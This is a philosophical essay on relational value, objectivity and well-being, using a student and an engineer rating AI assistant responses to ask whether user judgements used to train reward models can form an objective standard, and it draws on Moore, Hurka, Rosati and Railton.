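# Value for a person and objectivity: can users' judgements of AI help become an objective standard?

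## What do "personal", "relative", "subjective" and "objective" mean?

An AI assistant's response can help one person but not another. Philosophers call the value a thing has for a particular person *relational value*, or "good for", and contrast it with being *simply good*, which means good without reference to anyone it is good for. Metaethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies what claims about value mean and what, if anything, makes them true, while other branches study which things are good. Companies that build AI assistants face the same metaethical questions in practice, because they train and test their products partly on people's judgements of which responses are good.

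Suppose Ana is a student who wants to learn how to find faults in programs, and Ben is an engineer with a deadline in ten minutes. Both paste the same failing function into the same assistant and see the same two responses. Response A is corrected code, ready to run. Response B explains the fault and gives a hint about the repair. A is better for Ben, who needs working code immediately, but B is better for Ana, who will learn little from a repair she didn't make. Yet Ana is tired this evening, and she rates A higher.

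### Four claims about the same two responses

People sum up cases like this by saying that value is "relative" or "subjective" or "a personal matter". Those words can stand for at least four different claims:

1. B is better for Ana than A is.
2. Ana has a reason to choose B that Ben does not have.
3. From Ana's point of view this evening, A is better.
4. "B is better for Ana" is true from her tutor's standpoint and false from her own.

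"B is better for Ana" describes a relation between a response and a person. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, points out that ordinary English expresses this relation easily. A tax policy can be good for a politician's friends without being good, or good without being good for them. The beneficiary need not be a person, since rain is good for trees. Rønnow-Rasmussen, who has written at length on personal value, gives the example of a chess match with an unfair ending, which can be good for Bobby Fischer, bad for Boris Spassky and also bad, period. Some philosophers, including Hurka (2021) in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, doubt that "good for" names a distinct value, but the phrase at least works in ordinary English.

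A reason is *agent-relative* when it holds for one agent and need not hold for others. If Ana has promised her tutor to find the fault herself, she has a reason to leave A alone that Ben, who made no promise, does not have. Philosophers introduced agent-relative *value* to deal with a related problem. Most people think that Franz ought not to commit a murder even if it would prevent two others, one by Hans and one by Jens. This is hard to square with a theory on which everyone ought to bring about the best outcome, because two murders are worse than one. The theory could count Franz's murder as worse than the other two together, but then Hans would have to commit murder if that stopped Franz. So some philosophers give each agent a separate ranking of outcomes, in which each person's own murders are worse relative to that person.

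Schroeder argues that those rankings cannot simply list what is good for each agent, because promises and family ties sometimes demand sacrifice. If Ben has promised a trainee that he will use every fault as a lesson, he has a reason to pick B and miss his deadline, even though B is worse for him, and the reason is his alone. Schroeder also doubts that anyone has an independent understanding of agent-relative value. Thomas Nagel, whose 1970 book began the discussion, clearly distinguished reasons that everyone has from reasons that only some people have. He then stipulated that every reason is a reason to promote some state of affairs, and began writing about values instead of reasons. According to Schroeder, agent-relative values entered the discussion through that stipulation, and nobody since has found a way to derive them without it. Agent-relative reasons survive this criticism, and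 they are enough to account for Ana's promise.

Her high mark for A involves a different notion, the value a thing has from a person's point of view. Fritzson (2016), in *Good, Good For, and Good Relative To*, argues that "good for" a person and "good relative to" a person are different kinds of notion. "Good for" is a value notion. A speaker who uses it is evaluating something, and the link to a person is part of the value the speaker ascribes. "Good relative to" is a notion from the theory of value, used to explain the status of evaluations. Fritzson reads it as "good from that person's point of view". He grants that this reading is incomplete without an account of what makes a thing good from a point of view, and proposes that the person's pro and con attitudes, what she favours and disfavours, make it so.

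Something can be good from a person's point of view without being good for her. If Ana favours clean water for a town she will never visit, clean water there is good from her point of view although it does nothing for her. This evening she favours A, so A is better from her point of view even if B is better for her. We can also sensibly use both notions together and say that, from her tutor's point of view, B is good for Ana, which would be a muddle if the two phrases meant the same.

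Another theory defines "good for Jack" as good from Jack's point of view, and "simply good" as good from the point of view of the universe. Schroeder's *Value Theory* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that this theory has to explain what points of view are, such that both Jack and the universe can have one. Schroeder is suspicious of the phrase itself. If "from Sen's point of view" merely shifted a sentence to Amartya Sen's position, anybody could say "From Sen's point of view, I published an article in 1982", because Sen published one that year, but people don't talk that way. Schroeder finds the phrase most intelligible when it works like "Ana believes that". On this reading, "A is better from Ana's point of view" reports how things look to Ana, and she may be wrong.

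The claim about the tutor's standpoint and Ana's is an instance of *relativism about truth*, the disputed view that the same claim can be true from one standpoint and false from another. The example so far does not require this view. "B is better for Ana" and "A is better for Ben" are two claims about two people, and both can be true for everyone who considers them, just as a coat can fit Ana and be too small for Ben.

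### Three senses of "objective"

Something can be both relative and objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism* gives tallness as an example. John can be tall for a man and short for a professional basketball player, so tallness is relative, but thinking he is tall does not make him tall. Something can also be subjective without being relative. If "good" meant "Caesar approves of it", goodness would depend entirely on Caesar's mind, but everyone who called a thing good would be making the same claim, true or false for all of them.

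The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* concludes that the opposite of relativism is absolutism, the view that moral claims are true or false without reference to any individual or group. Relativism can therefore be objective. For example, someone could hold that different castes have different duties and that this is simply how the universe is. According to the same entry, many studies meant to test whether ordinary people believe in objective morality seem to have tested whether they believe in absolute morality instead.

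"Objective" itself has to be divided into different senses, as the entry's example of a diamond shows. The diamond consists of carbon whatever anyone thinks, and everyone could be wrong about it. Its value of $1,000 does seem to depend on what people think, because if they all thought it was worth more, it would be. The entry therefore counts the price as a non-objective fact. But a single buyer who thinks the diamond is worth $50 is still mistaken, and her opinion does not lower the price.

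A claim is *judgement-independent* when the judge's opinion does not make it true, so the judge can be wrong. It meets a stronger condition, being *attitude-independent*, when its truth does not depend on anyone's desires, feelings or approval either. The claim that the diamond is carbon meets both conditions, while a claim about its price, with a lone buyer as the judge, meets only the weaker one. Milo (1995), in *Contractarian Constructivism*, describes the stronger condition as independence from our "affective or volitional responses", roughly our feelings and our will. He also reports that some philosophers concede that moral facts fail this condition, but reply that a picture of reality with no room for such facts leaves out too much.

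People also call a result objective when it comes from an open method that different assessors can repeat and criticise. This is called *procedural objectivity*. For example, a teacher might give half of a class responses like A and the other half responses like B, then test everybody a week later, without an assistant, on a new function with a similar fault. A second teacher could repeat the trial and criticise its design. However, a method can be open and repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. A hundred assessors can count the stars that users gave to a response and get the same total, but they may still not know whether anybody learned to debug.

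The first two conditions give different results for "B is better for Ana". If the claim is true, it is partly because Ana wants to learn debugging, and B helps her do that where A does not. If she were never going to write another program, the claim would lose its support, so on this explanation it is not attitude-independent. But whether B helps her learn debugging depends on how people learn, and her mark for A does not settle it. Ana, Ben, her tutor and the company that built the assistant can all be wrong about it. The claim is therefore judgement-independent, which is how value can be personal without being a matter of opinion.

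There is a gap in that argument. Ana also wants to be done for the evening, and A serves that want very well. Anyone who says that B is better for her overall is saying that her wish to learn counts for more than her wish to stop, and they need to give a reason. One reply is to make Ana's present verdict final, so that whatever she now judges best for her is best for her. That reply has a serious drawback, because it merges her judgement that a response is best for her with the attitude that makes it best for her. Ana could then never be mistaken about which response served her.

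Explaining "B is better for Ana" by what Ana wants is a form of *subjectivism about a person's good*, the view that what is good for someone depends on her own attitudes, actual or idealised. Woodard, in *Subjective Theories of Well-Being*, describes such theories as explaining a person's good by her psychological states. Their defenders disagree about which states matter (candidates include desires, beliefs and cares) and about whether to correct those states for factual errors first. An objective theory of well-being might instead hold that skill is good for Ana whether or not she cares about it. On such a theory, "B is better for Ana" could also meet the stronger condition.

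In metaethics, "subjectivism" often means the view that a moral judgement reports the speaker's own attitudes, so that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". Subjectivism about a person's good is easily confused with this view, but it concerns the attitudes of the person whose good is in question, whoever is speaking. If Ben says that B is better for Ana, her wants, not his, affect whether he is right. He is making a claim about someone else, which he can get right or wrong. Ana's own judgement is the harder case because she is both the judge and the beneficiary.

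Philosophers have long treated morality, too, as both objective and related to persons. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, holds that moral properties are "objective, though relational". He thinks that the criteria of moral assessment are perfectly general and that, by their nature, no one kind of life is likely to suit everybody. He also distinguishes what a person values from how something measures up to a standard she accepts as genuine. In his example, a knave grants that his own attitude is unjust and then asks why that should matter to him. The knave understands justice but does not care about it. Likewise, Ana can agree without contradiction that B would teach her more and still give A the higher mark.

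Philosophers still disagree about exactly where to draw the border between subjective and objective theories of well-being. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, argue that different ways of drawing it classify the same theories differently and change how strong familiar arguments are. They draw it according to the role a theory gives to attitudes that lack any warrant. "Judgement-independent" and "attitude-independent" are clumsier terms than "objective", but each has a definite meaning.

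### How people judge AI responses

People judge AI responses mostly by ratings and by choices. In a rating, a user or a paid assessor gives a single response a mark, perhaps a thumbs-up or a number of stars. In a pairwise choice, she sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the one she thinks is better. Developers collect many of these judgements and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number r, used to predict which responses people prefer. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person picks A over B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point for A gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its numbers fit the collected choices as well as possible. The developers then train the assistant to produce responses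 that the reward model scores highly, so the judges' preferences shape what later users get.

Such a collection records Ana's verdict as a point in favour of A. The usual question, "Which response is better?", leaves out whom the response is better for. It is like "that is a good knife", where the speaker ranks a thing among others of its kind without naming anyone who benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this use of "good" from the one in "it is good for him to talk to her". Ana and Ben pasted in the same function, so a reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the response must give A the same score for both of them.

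Two questions remain. The first is whether a single *user-relative judgement*, a judgement of how well a response serves a particular user, can be objective, and in which of the three senses. The second is whether many such judgements can combine into an objective standard. Ana and Ben, for example, judged the same two responses with different needs, and one of them was tired at the time.

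## Is there such a thing as being good for someone?

Saying that response B is better for Ana seems to credit B with a kind of value that involves her. Some philosophers deny that this kind of value exists. They accept that B helps Ana learn and that her learning may be good, but they deny that B's being good *for Ana* is a further fact. The dispute is about final value, the value of things worth having for their own sake. B is only a means, so the dispute concerns the value of what it leads to, such as Ana's skill. Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, describes three possible positions: all final value is value for someone, all of it is simple goodness, or both kinds exist.

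### Moore's challenge

G. E. Moore issued the classic challenge in 1903, in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica*. His target was egoism, which he defined as the doctrine that each person should regard her own greatest happiness as the only good thing. He thought egoism owed its appeal to the common phrase "my own good", and he asked what the phrase could mean.

Suppose Ana learns to find faults in programs and counts this skill as part of her own good. Moore argued that although the skill belongs to her, its goodness cannot, any more than a thing can exist for one person only. So "my own good" can mean only that something I have is good, or that my having it is good, and in both cases "good" means good absolutely. Reading the phrase as "what I think good" does not make the goodness hers either, because her having the skill is good absolutely if she is right and not good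 at all if she is wrong.

Moore then concluded that if Ana has any reason to pursue the skill, it must be that her having it is good absolutely, which is a reason for everyone. On this view, Ben and her tutor have as much reason as Ana to aim at her having the skill, as far as they are able and as long as they give up nothing better by doing so.

If that is right, egoism contradicts itself. The egoist holds that Ana ought to pursue only her own happiness for its own sake. This can be true only if her happiness is the sole good, in which case Ben ought to pursue only Ana's happiness for its own sake too. But the egoist makes the same claim for Ben's happiness and everyone else's. Many different things would then each be the only good thing, which Moore called "an absolute contradiction".

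Henry Sidgwick, whom Moore was criticising, allowed that a person's happiness might be the ultimate rational end *for himself* without being part of any universal good. Moore replied that "good for him" could mean one of four things. The end might belong to him alone. It might be the only thing he ought to aim at, because that is how he can do the most good. It might be what he desires or thinks good. Or it might be especially fitting that he should aim at what is his own. In each case, Moore argued, the person has no reason to pursue the end unless his having or pursuing it is good absolutely.

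The contradiction depends on Moore's view that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define. Hurka agrees with Moore that "good for" names no distinct value, but he points out that Sidgwick defined the good as what a person ought to desire. What is good in that sense can differ between Ana and Ben, because they may have reason to desire different things. So an egoist who says only that each person has most reason to pursue her own happiness does not contradict herself.

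This repair rescues egoism, but it supplies agent-relative reasons, which are different from a person's welfare. W. D. Ross, for example, held that other people's pleasure is good relative to a person but her own is not, so she has a duty to promote theirs but not hers. Nobody would conclude that her welfare consists of other people's pleasure. So Moore's doubt about "good for", in the sense of benefiting someone, remains even though his argument against egoism fails.

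### Regan's dilemma

Regan (2004), in *Why Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, revived the challenge and directed it at the idea of well-being. He accepts that each of us should care about what goes on in other people's lives, but he doubts that we should understand this as an obligation to promote their well-being.

*Objectivism and Relational Good* (Rosati 2007), a reply to Regan, presents his argument as a dilemma. We might take the "for" seriously by making a person's good depend on her own evaluation of her life, as L. W. Sumner does. A life of trivial pursuits could then be as valuable as Bach's or Darwin's, and have as strong a claim on other people's help, if the person living it was equally satisfied. Regan finds this implausible, and says that the "for" has undermined the "good". Alternatively, we might stress excellence, as James Griffin's theory partly does. Then the "for" indicates only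 whose life the excellent thing occurs in, and the value is Moore's absolute goodness again.

Ana's evening shows both sides of the dilemma. If response A is better for her only because she is tired and prefers it, Ben may wonder why her preference should matter to him. If her tutor answers that debugging is a skill worth having, the tutor seems to be praising something that would be good in anyone's life and happens to be found in Ana's.

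Sumner's defenders can accept the comparison with Bach more easily than Regan can. They can say that the trivial life was as good for the person who led it as Bach's was for Bach, but that Bach's was better in some other way, such as in what it achieved. They have more trouble explaining why satisfaction of that sort should give other people a reason to act. Regan thinks that a "good for" independent of absolute goodness has no claim on anyone except the person whose good it is.

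### Hurka's redundancy argument

Defenders of "good for" often appeal to its common use in ordinary speech, but Hurka replies that the phrase has too many ordinary meanings to support them. Often it is purely descriptive. Regular oil changes are good for a car, a tax cut was good for corporations because it raised their profits, and vegetables are good for people because they promote health. The phrase can also have what philosophers call a locative meaning, that something is simply good and is a state of the person. It can mean that something suits a person's abilities, as literary fiction suits an adult and not an infant. Most everyday uses describe means to something else, so people who heard that pleasure was good for them would expect to learn about an effect on, for example, their blood pressure.

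The concept Hurka attacks is none of these. Its defenders want it to be evaluative, so that hedonists and their opponents can argue about what is good for people without either side winning by definition. (If "good for" just meant "fulfils a desire of", anyone who said that only pleasure was good for people would be misusing the words.) They also want it to be distinct from simple goodness. Hurka asks what such a concept would add to ethics, and compares two arguments. The first uses both concepts:

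1. We ought to promote what is simply good.
2. Only what is good for individuals is simply good.
3. Only pleasure is good for individuals.
4. So only pleasure is simply good.
5. So we ought to promote only pleasure.

The second uses only one:

1. We ought to promote what is simply good.
2. Only pleasure is simply good.
3. So we ought to promote only pleasure.

Both arguments support the same acts for the same reason. Pleasure is only an example, and anyone who prefers knowledge or the fulfilment of desires can substitute that.

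The usual way to distinguish "good for" from "simply good" is to say that only "good for" is "subject-relative". Hurka thinks defenders of this view tend to conflate two claims. One is that the *ground* of the value, the facts that make a thing good for someone, must connect the thing with her. The happiness of beings on a distant planet that Ana has never heard of may be simply good, but it cannot be good for her. Peter Railton further requires that what is good for a person find some resonance in her attitudes, and Richard Kraut requires that it suit her nature. Hurka accepts that "good for" needs a ground of this kind, but he says simple goodness can have one too. Many philosophers have thought knowledge simply good, for example, and knowledge is a relation between a belief and the world. Someone who never uses "good for" can still hold that Ana's acquiring a skill is simply good *because*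 she wants it or because it develops her capacities.

The other claim is about the *resulting value*, which is supposed to be a value-for-Ana in itself, whatever produced it. Hurka says he cannot find any meaning for "for" here. It cannot mean that Ana believes in the value, or that only she has reason to pursue it, since many who believe in well-being think it gives everyone reasons. Its defenders might say that the notion cannot be analysed, just as Moore said of "good". But Moore could at least claim that his notion explained something, because a thing's being good would explain why we ought to desire it. "Good for Ana because she enjoys it" does not seem to explain "simply good because she enjoys it" in the same way, since her enjoyment already explains why the thing is simply good.

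Perhaps relational value explains why it matters whose good we promote. If we can give a small pleasure to Ana or a slightly larger one to Ben, we should feel some conflict, whereas nobody feels torn between $20 and $50. Hurka answers that Ana's pleasure and Ben's are separate instances of simple goodness. When we choose Ben's, we can regret that Ana's will not exist. When we choose the $50, we lose nothing that the $20 would have given us.

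Hurka also argues that we need more than the concept of "good for" to choose between outcomes. If one outcome is better for Ana and another is better for Ben, we still don't know which to bring about. To decide, we need a sense of "better" that is neutral between them, which he thinks is simple goodness under another name.

Hurka's case about grounds is convincing, because simple goodness can depend on a relation to a person. His case about the resulting value is less secure. He concedes that it is hard to prove that an unanalysable concept doesn't exist, so he has to rely on the claim that we don't need it.

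### Attempts to give "good for" some work

Rosati thinks Moore mistook the form of "X is good for P". He read it as "(X is good) for P", which adds a person to a goodness that is already complete. She reads it as xGp, where G is a single relation between the thing x and the person p. "Taller than" works the same way, since "Ben is taller than Ana" does not mean that Ben is tall, with Ana added. Rosati's own comparison is "The Corolla is a good car", which nobody takes to mean that the Corolla is absolutely good and is also a car. If she is right, Moore had no need to look for a way to attach "my" to absolute goodness. That would remove his original argument but not Hurka's, because a phrase can express a relation and still contribute nothing to ethics.

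Rosati proposes that a thing's value for a person has its source in the value of the person. Ana's welfare matters because Ana matters. This gives "good for" a role in raising children, choosing how to live and making social policy, where the aim is to find what fits a particular person or people. Rosati admits that she has no very interesting answer to what the value of persons consists in. As a first approximation, she suggests that persons are in themselves sources of legitimate demands. Donald Regan wrote that he looked for some deep worth in himself that made it important what happened to him, and did not find it. He thought that much of what went on in his life had value, but that this value did not depend on any worth of his. Hurka is willing to suppose that persons have value, but objects that someone could then say that persons are simply good and that this makes their pleasure simply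 good too.

Rosati's argument from self-interest is better. She objects that Regan leaves no room for self-interest, since on his view a person can act on her desires at the expense of the good but cannot act for her own good as such. Suppose again that Ben keeps his promise to the trainee even though it means missing his deadline. Keeping the promise may be good, and it is part of his life, yet most people would say he gave something up.

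Hurka can handle this by adding a descriptive condition, as he does for deserved punishment, which may be simply good without being good for the person punished. Something would then be good for Ben if it is simply good, is a state of Ben, and is good because it pleases him or fulfils his desires. But two people may agree that keeping the promise was a simply good part of Ben's life and still disagree about whether it benefited him. If "benefited" is only shorthand for whatever condition each of them has chosen, they have nothing to disagree about. Hurka accepts that philosophers in such disputes may be talking past each other. Anyone who thinks the disagreement is real has a reason to keep "good for".

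Stephen Darwall, in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), tried to say what such a disagreement would be about. On his analysis, what is good for someone is what one should want for her out of care for her, for her own sake. To find out whether B is better for Ana, we would ask what someone who cared about Ana should want her to have. Hurka repeats the common objection that this seems circular, because caring for someone is arguably just wanting what is good for her, and the analysis would then use the notion it set out to explain. As Rosati describes it, Darwall replies that care is a basic attitude directed at the person herself, so we can identify it without first knowing what her good is. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether we can recognise care without checking that it aims at somebody's benefit. Rosati thinks the analysis fails as it stands but contains the insight that a person's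 welfare is what we should want for her because we appreciate her value.

Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *For Kevin's Sake*, offers a similar analysis that does not require the person to have any value. He proposes that a thing is valuable for a person when there are reasons to favour it for its own sake, *for that person's sake*. The analysis of something simply good leaves out the last phrase. He uses "sake" in a neutral sense, so "for Ana's sake" means that the favouring ends with Ana and serves no further purpose. If "sake" meant "good", this analysis would be circular too. The usual translation in some languages contains the word for good, as in the French *pour son bien*, but the Swedish *för hans skull* does not. On this analysis, bad people can have things that are good for them, and a thing can have value for someone who will never be able to recognise it.

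Rønnow-Rasmussen calls his position dualist because it recognises both simple goodness and "good for". He tests it on a case from Krister Bykvist, in which a man in a boat can save only one of two drowning children, his own child or a stranger. Both rescues would be equally good, yet it is fitting for the father to want more strongly to save his own child. If "better" just means "fitting to want more", saving his child would have to be both equally good and better. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that the rescues have equal impersonal value, but that saving his own child also has value for the father. The father needn't be thinking of himself, since he has weightier reasons to act for his child's sake. This solves the puzzle, but it doesn't force anyone to accept "good for", because agent-relative goodness would also solve it by allowing the father's reasons to differ from a stranger's.

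In Hurka's account, Kraut goes furthest and rejects simple goodness altogether. He compares it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once invoked to explain burning, and says ethics can do without it. He objects that it would make us count a pleasure twice, once as good for the person who has it and again as simply good. He also describes a mathematician who teaches her son the subject only because it is good that mathematical knowledge should exist, with no thought of whether he will enjoy it or benefit from it. Kraut finds her attitude "chilly". Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, would keep all the ordinary conceptions of goodness, but she thinks things are good, whether of their kind or just plain good, because they are good for someone.

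Hurka answers that double counting arises only if "good for" is an independent source of reasons, which he denies. He also thinks he can criticise the mathematician without Kraut's concept, because her son's enjoyment is a greater simple good than the progress of mathematics. He even allows a distinction between more and less personal goods. Enjoyment makes the world better only by making a particular life better, whereas a new theorem might make the world better without improving anyone's life. That comes close to what Kraut wanted, but they still differ over whether a person's life going better is one more instance of goodness or something we should want for her sake.

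### Does one person's good give everyone a reason?

Moore thought that if Ana's good is a good at all, everyone has a reason to promote it. Many people find this hard to believe. Jan Narveson objected to Rosati that someone else does not necessarily have a reason to help him get something just because it satisfies one of his desires. Kraut objected that each of us needs help only from certain people, so we have no reason to suppose that everyone should help.

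Rosati nevertheless holds that a person's good gives reasons to everyone, because ordinary moral thought assumes that other people's good has some claim on us. She thinks it can seem otherwise because most of these reasons are weak in practice. It makes sense to divide the labour and look after the people we know best. A parent also has special obligations to a child that strangers lack. Above all, a person's good consists partly in actively pursuing a way of life herself, so outsiders who try to promote it may undermine it. On this account, Ben has some reason to want Ana to learn debugging, but he should ordinarily leave it to her.

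Theunissen (2023), in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that persons have a value prior to their good. Reading a novel can be good for someone because it enlarges her understanding and imagination. Theunissen thinks this fully explains the value of reading it, so we don't need to add that the reader herself is valuable. Rosati, by contrast, holds that Ana's welfare matters because Ana matters. Theunissen does think human beings have value, but she explains it by their capacity to be good for themselves, that is, to live well by caring about worthwhile things.

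Theunissen then has to explain why what is good for one person should concern anybody else. Her answer adapts a distinction made by Thomas Nagel, who thought that anyone has reason to want another person's pain to stop, but that someone's ambition to climb Mount Kilimanjaro gives reasons only to the climber. Theunissen thinks he was wrong about the climb. People who have no wish to climb the mountain can still see that doing so takes skill, training and trust, and that such activities are part of a good human life. In the same way, Ben can see why learning to find faults is good for Ana without sharing her point of view, even if he has no interest in teaching or in learning anything himself.

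This is a good answer to Hurka's suspicion that a relational value could give reasons only to the person it is related to. But Theunissen relies on facts about the human good that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Someone who thinks the skill is good for Ana only because she wants it therefore needs another explanation of why her wanting it should matter to Ben. They could say, with Rosati, that Ana matters, or, with Hurka, that the fulfilment of her desire is simply good.

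### What turns on the dispute

Moore's followers can accept much of what people say about helping someone. They can agree that B serves Ana's aim of learning to debug and that A serves Ben's aim of meeting his deadline. Hurka does not dispute these descriptive claims, but he denies that there is a separate evaluative property of being good for Ana. Once we specify the aim or outcome we mean, we can begin to answer several questions with descriptive claims alone: whether Ana can be mistaken about what a response did for her, whether two users who rate it differently are contradicting each other, and whether ratings track what users learned.

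But as Hurka notes, we can agree that something is good for a person in a merely descriptive sense and still deny that anyone has a reason to pursue it. For example, a response that helps a burglar open a safe serves his aim. We also can't tell from description alone whether Ana's wish to learn should count for more than her wish to stop for the evening. That takes a judgement of value, which either side can supply. Hurka would ask which outcome in Ana's life is better, and Rosati would ask which is better for her, though they could give the same answer.

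The stronger claim, that "good for" is a distinct value, makes more difference when several people are involved. If help to Ana and help to Ben are two amounts of the same simple goodness, they share a quantity that can in principle be compared or averaged, however hard it is to measure in practice. If one is a value for Ana and the other a value for Ben, we need an explanation of what makes them comparable. Rosati thinks defenders of "good for" have plenty to say about this, but leaves it for another occasion. Rønnow-Rasmussen concedes that recognising both kinds of value makes comparison and aggregation complicated, "and perhaps even impossible".

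The claim also affects who should decide what counts as helping someone. If Ana's good consists partly in her own pursuit of a way of life, as Rosati holds, then an outsider who overrules her can damage the good he means to promote, even when he is right about debugging. A follower of Moore could reach the same practical conclusion, but he would have to argue that self-direction is simply good, and then weigh it against the other good that overruling her might do.

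## Can people be wrong about what is good for them?

Ana's tutor thinks she was wrong to mark response A above response B, because B would have done her more good. He assumes that people can be wrong about what is good for them. Most theories of well-being allow this, but they disagree about what a person can be wrong about. Ana may be wrong to think that reading a repair will teach her as much as making one. It is more controversial to say that she is wrong to care more about a free evening than about learning to debug.

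### Theories that leave little room for error

On the simplest theory, what is good for Ana is whatever she actually wants. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two examples that count against it. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would make her unhappy, so she wouldn't benefit from getting what she wants. A man who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though he would love it and so benefit from it.

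Defenders of the theory can repair it by counting only *intrinsic* desires, which are desires for things as ends rather than as means. Perhaps the woman wants a happy marriage and sees her sweetheart only as a way to get one. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, takes this approach. If a person gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, Hubin treats the disappointment as a sign that she never intrinsically desired it. On this view, she can be wrong about how to achieve her ends, and even about what they are, but they still determine what is good for her.

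Fritzson, who distinguished "good for" from "good relative to", has also proposed that a thing is good for a person, relative to some subject, insofar as that subject actually favours it for the person's sake. In his example, if Fritzson wants Elisabeth to win a competition, and wants this for her sake, then winning is good for her relative to him. He accepts that this could be so even if Elisabeth doesn't care about the competition at all. Rønnow-Rasmussen's similar analysis requires *reasons* to favour the thing for her sake, but Fritzson's requires only that somebody does favour it for her sake.

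Fritzson allows for one kind of error by suggesting the proviso that a thing must really have the features for which the subject favours it. Suppose someone wants Elisabeth to win a competition because he thinks it is the most prestigious in her sport, but it isn't. Then winning it is not good for her relative to him. Winning the competition that really is the most prestigious would be good for her relative to him, even if he has never heard of it.

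Now suppose that the tutor favours B for Ana's sake, that Ana favours A for her own sake, and that both have an accurate picture of the responses. B is then good for Ana relative to the tutor, and A is good for Ana relative to Ana. If someone asks which is *really* good for her, Fritzson's answer is that neither is, because on his view things are good for people only from some subject's perspective. The tutor can correct Ana's picture of A, but he can't show that she is wrong to care about her evening. (Fritzson treats well-being as only one of the things that can be good for someone, so his analysis is not a theory of well-being in the usual sense.)

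In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, L. W. Sumner (1992) went back to the classical utilitarians to see what was worth saving in hedonism. He separated out a theory on which a life goes well for someone if and only if they experience it, or its main ingredients, as agreeable or satisfying. In later work, he also required the satisfaction to be authentic, meaning informed and autonomous (Petersen 2009).

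Without its authenticity conditions, Sumner's theory would leave hardly any room for error. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025), hedonism is based on affective states such as pleasure, and desire theories are based on states of wanting, but cognitive states, which involve reasoning, have no corresponding theory. Life satisfaction can provide one, because it is at least partly a judgement about one's life. Under the authenticity conditions, that judgement can be mistaken in two ways. A man may be content with his marriage only because he doesn't know that his wife is deceiving him. Or a woman may be content with very little because her upbringing taught her to expect very little.

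It is hard to say which satisfactions fail these conditions without using an outside standard. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, argues that theories like Sumner's have to separate flawed attitudes from sound ones, and that this is especially difficult for anyone who wants the individual's own perspective to be decisive. Bognar, in *Authentic Happiness* (2010), thinks that the conditions of authenticity lead Sumner to an extreme form of subjectivism. If Sumner lets each person judge which of her own attitudes are flawed, his theory may correct too few of them, but if he relies on an outside standard, he may have to give up subjectivism.

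### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Peter Railton looks instead at what a person *would* want if she knew more. In *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), a collection that includes *Moral Realism*, he begins by comparing wants with tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar, the taster and the surroundings. Similarly, facts about a person, a thing and the situation explain why she wants it. Railton calls these facts the *reduction basis* of the want. But people often want things out of ignorance or confusion, as they tend to notice afterwards, so wanting something isn't enough to make it good for them.

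Railton therefore imagines giving a person, A, complete information about her body, mind, history and circumstances, and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, so that she also makes no errors in choosing means to her ends. This improved version of her is A+. What A+ wants for herself may be of no use to A, since A+ might want to spend her days on mathematical problems that A couldn't follow. So Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find herself in A's actual condition and circumstances.

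In Railton's example, Lonnie feels miserable while travelling in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows all this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help him, even with his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

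Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, his present tastes, the tastes he could acquire and the effects of the available drinks give him an *objective interest* in clear liquids. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them, so the liquids aren't good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Railton then defines a person's good in terms of such interests: something is non-morally good for A if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of A's.

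Railton argues that these interests help to explain what happens to people. Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear liquids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie remains listless, because Tad's wants matched his interests better. This explanation works even if Tad was just lucky. Tad's belief that his wants matched his interests would not explain the difference, because Lonnie could believe the same about wanting milk and still feel terrible.

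Lonnie can also learn from experience. In Railton's story he drinks the milk, feels worse, and then notices a sign for 7-Up, which is familiar too. He drinks several bottles and wakes up the next morning feeling much better. After more trips like this he comes to want clear drinks whenever he falls ill abroad, perhaps without ever learning about dehydration. Railton thinks that trial and error often brings people's wants closer to their interests, because a species in which this never happened would probably not last long. But he admits that the process is unreliable. A person may never have the experience that would correct her, and she may learn wants from her culture that conflict with her interests.

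If Railton is right, we should expect people to judge their own interests better than outsiders do, other things being equal, and to improve with experience. He says he is in no position to declare these predictions correct, although they agree with widely held views.

On this account, a person's good depends on what she is like, but she still has to discover it. Lonnie and Tad could have different interests if their bodies or temperaments differed, and Railton doesn't assume that everyone has the same interests, even in things worth having for their own sake. The claim that clear liquids are good for Lonnie is judgement-independent, like "B is better for Ana", but it isn't fully attitude-independent, because his tastes and what he could come to like help make it true.

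Lonnie is an easy case, however. He already wants to settle his stomach and is mistaken about how to do it, so Hubin could also say that milk is bad for him. Another of Railton's examples comes closer to correcting a person's ends. An undergraduate who thinks he is cut out to be a mathematician takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer a career in philosophy, which would suit his aptitudes and attitudes better.

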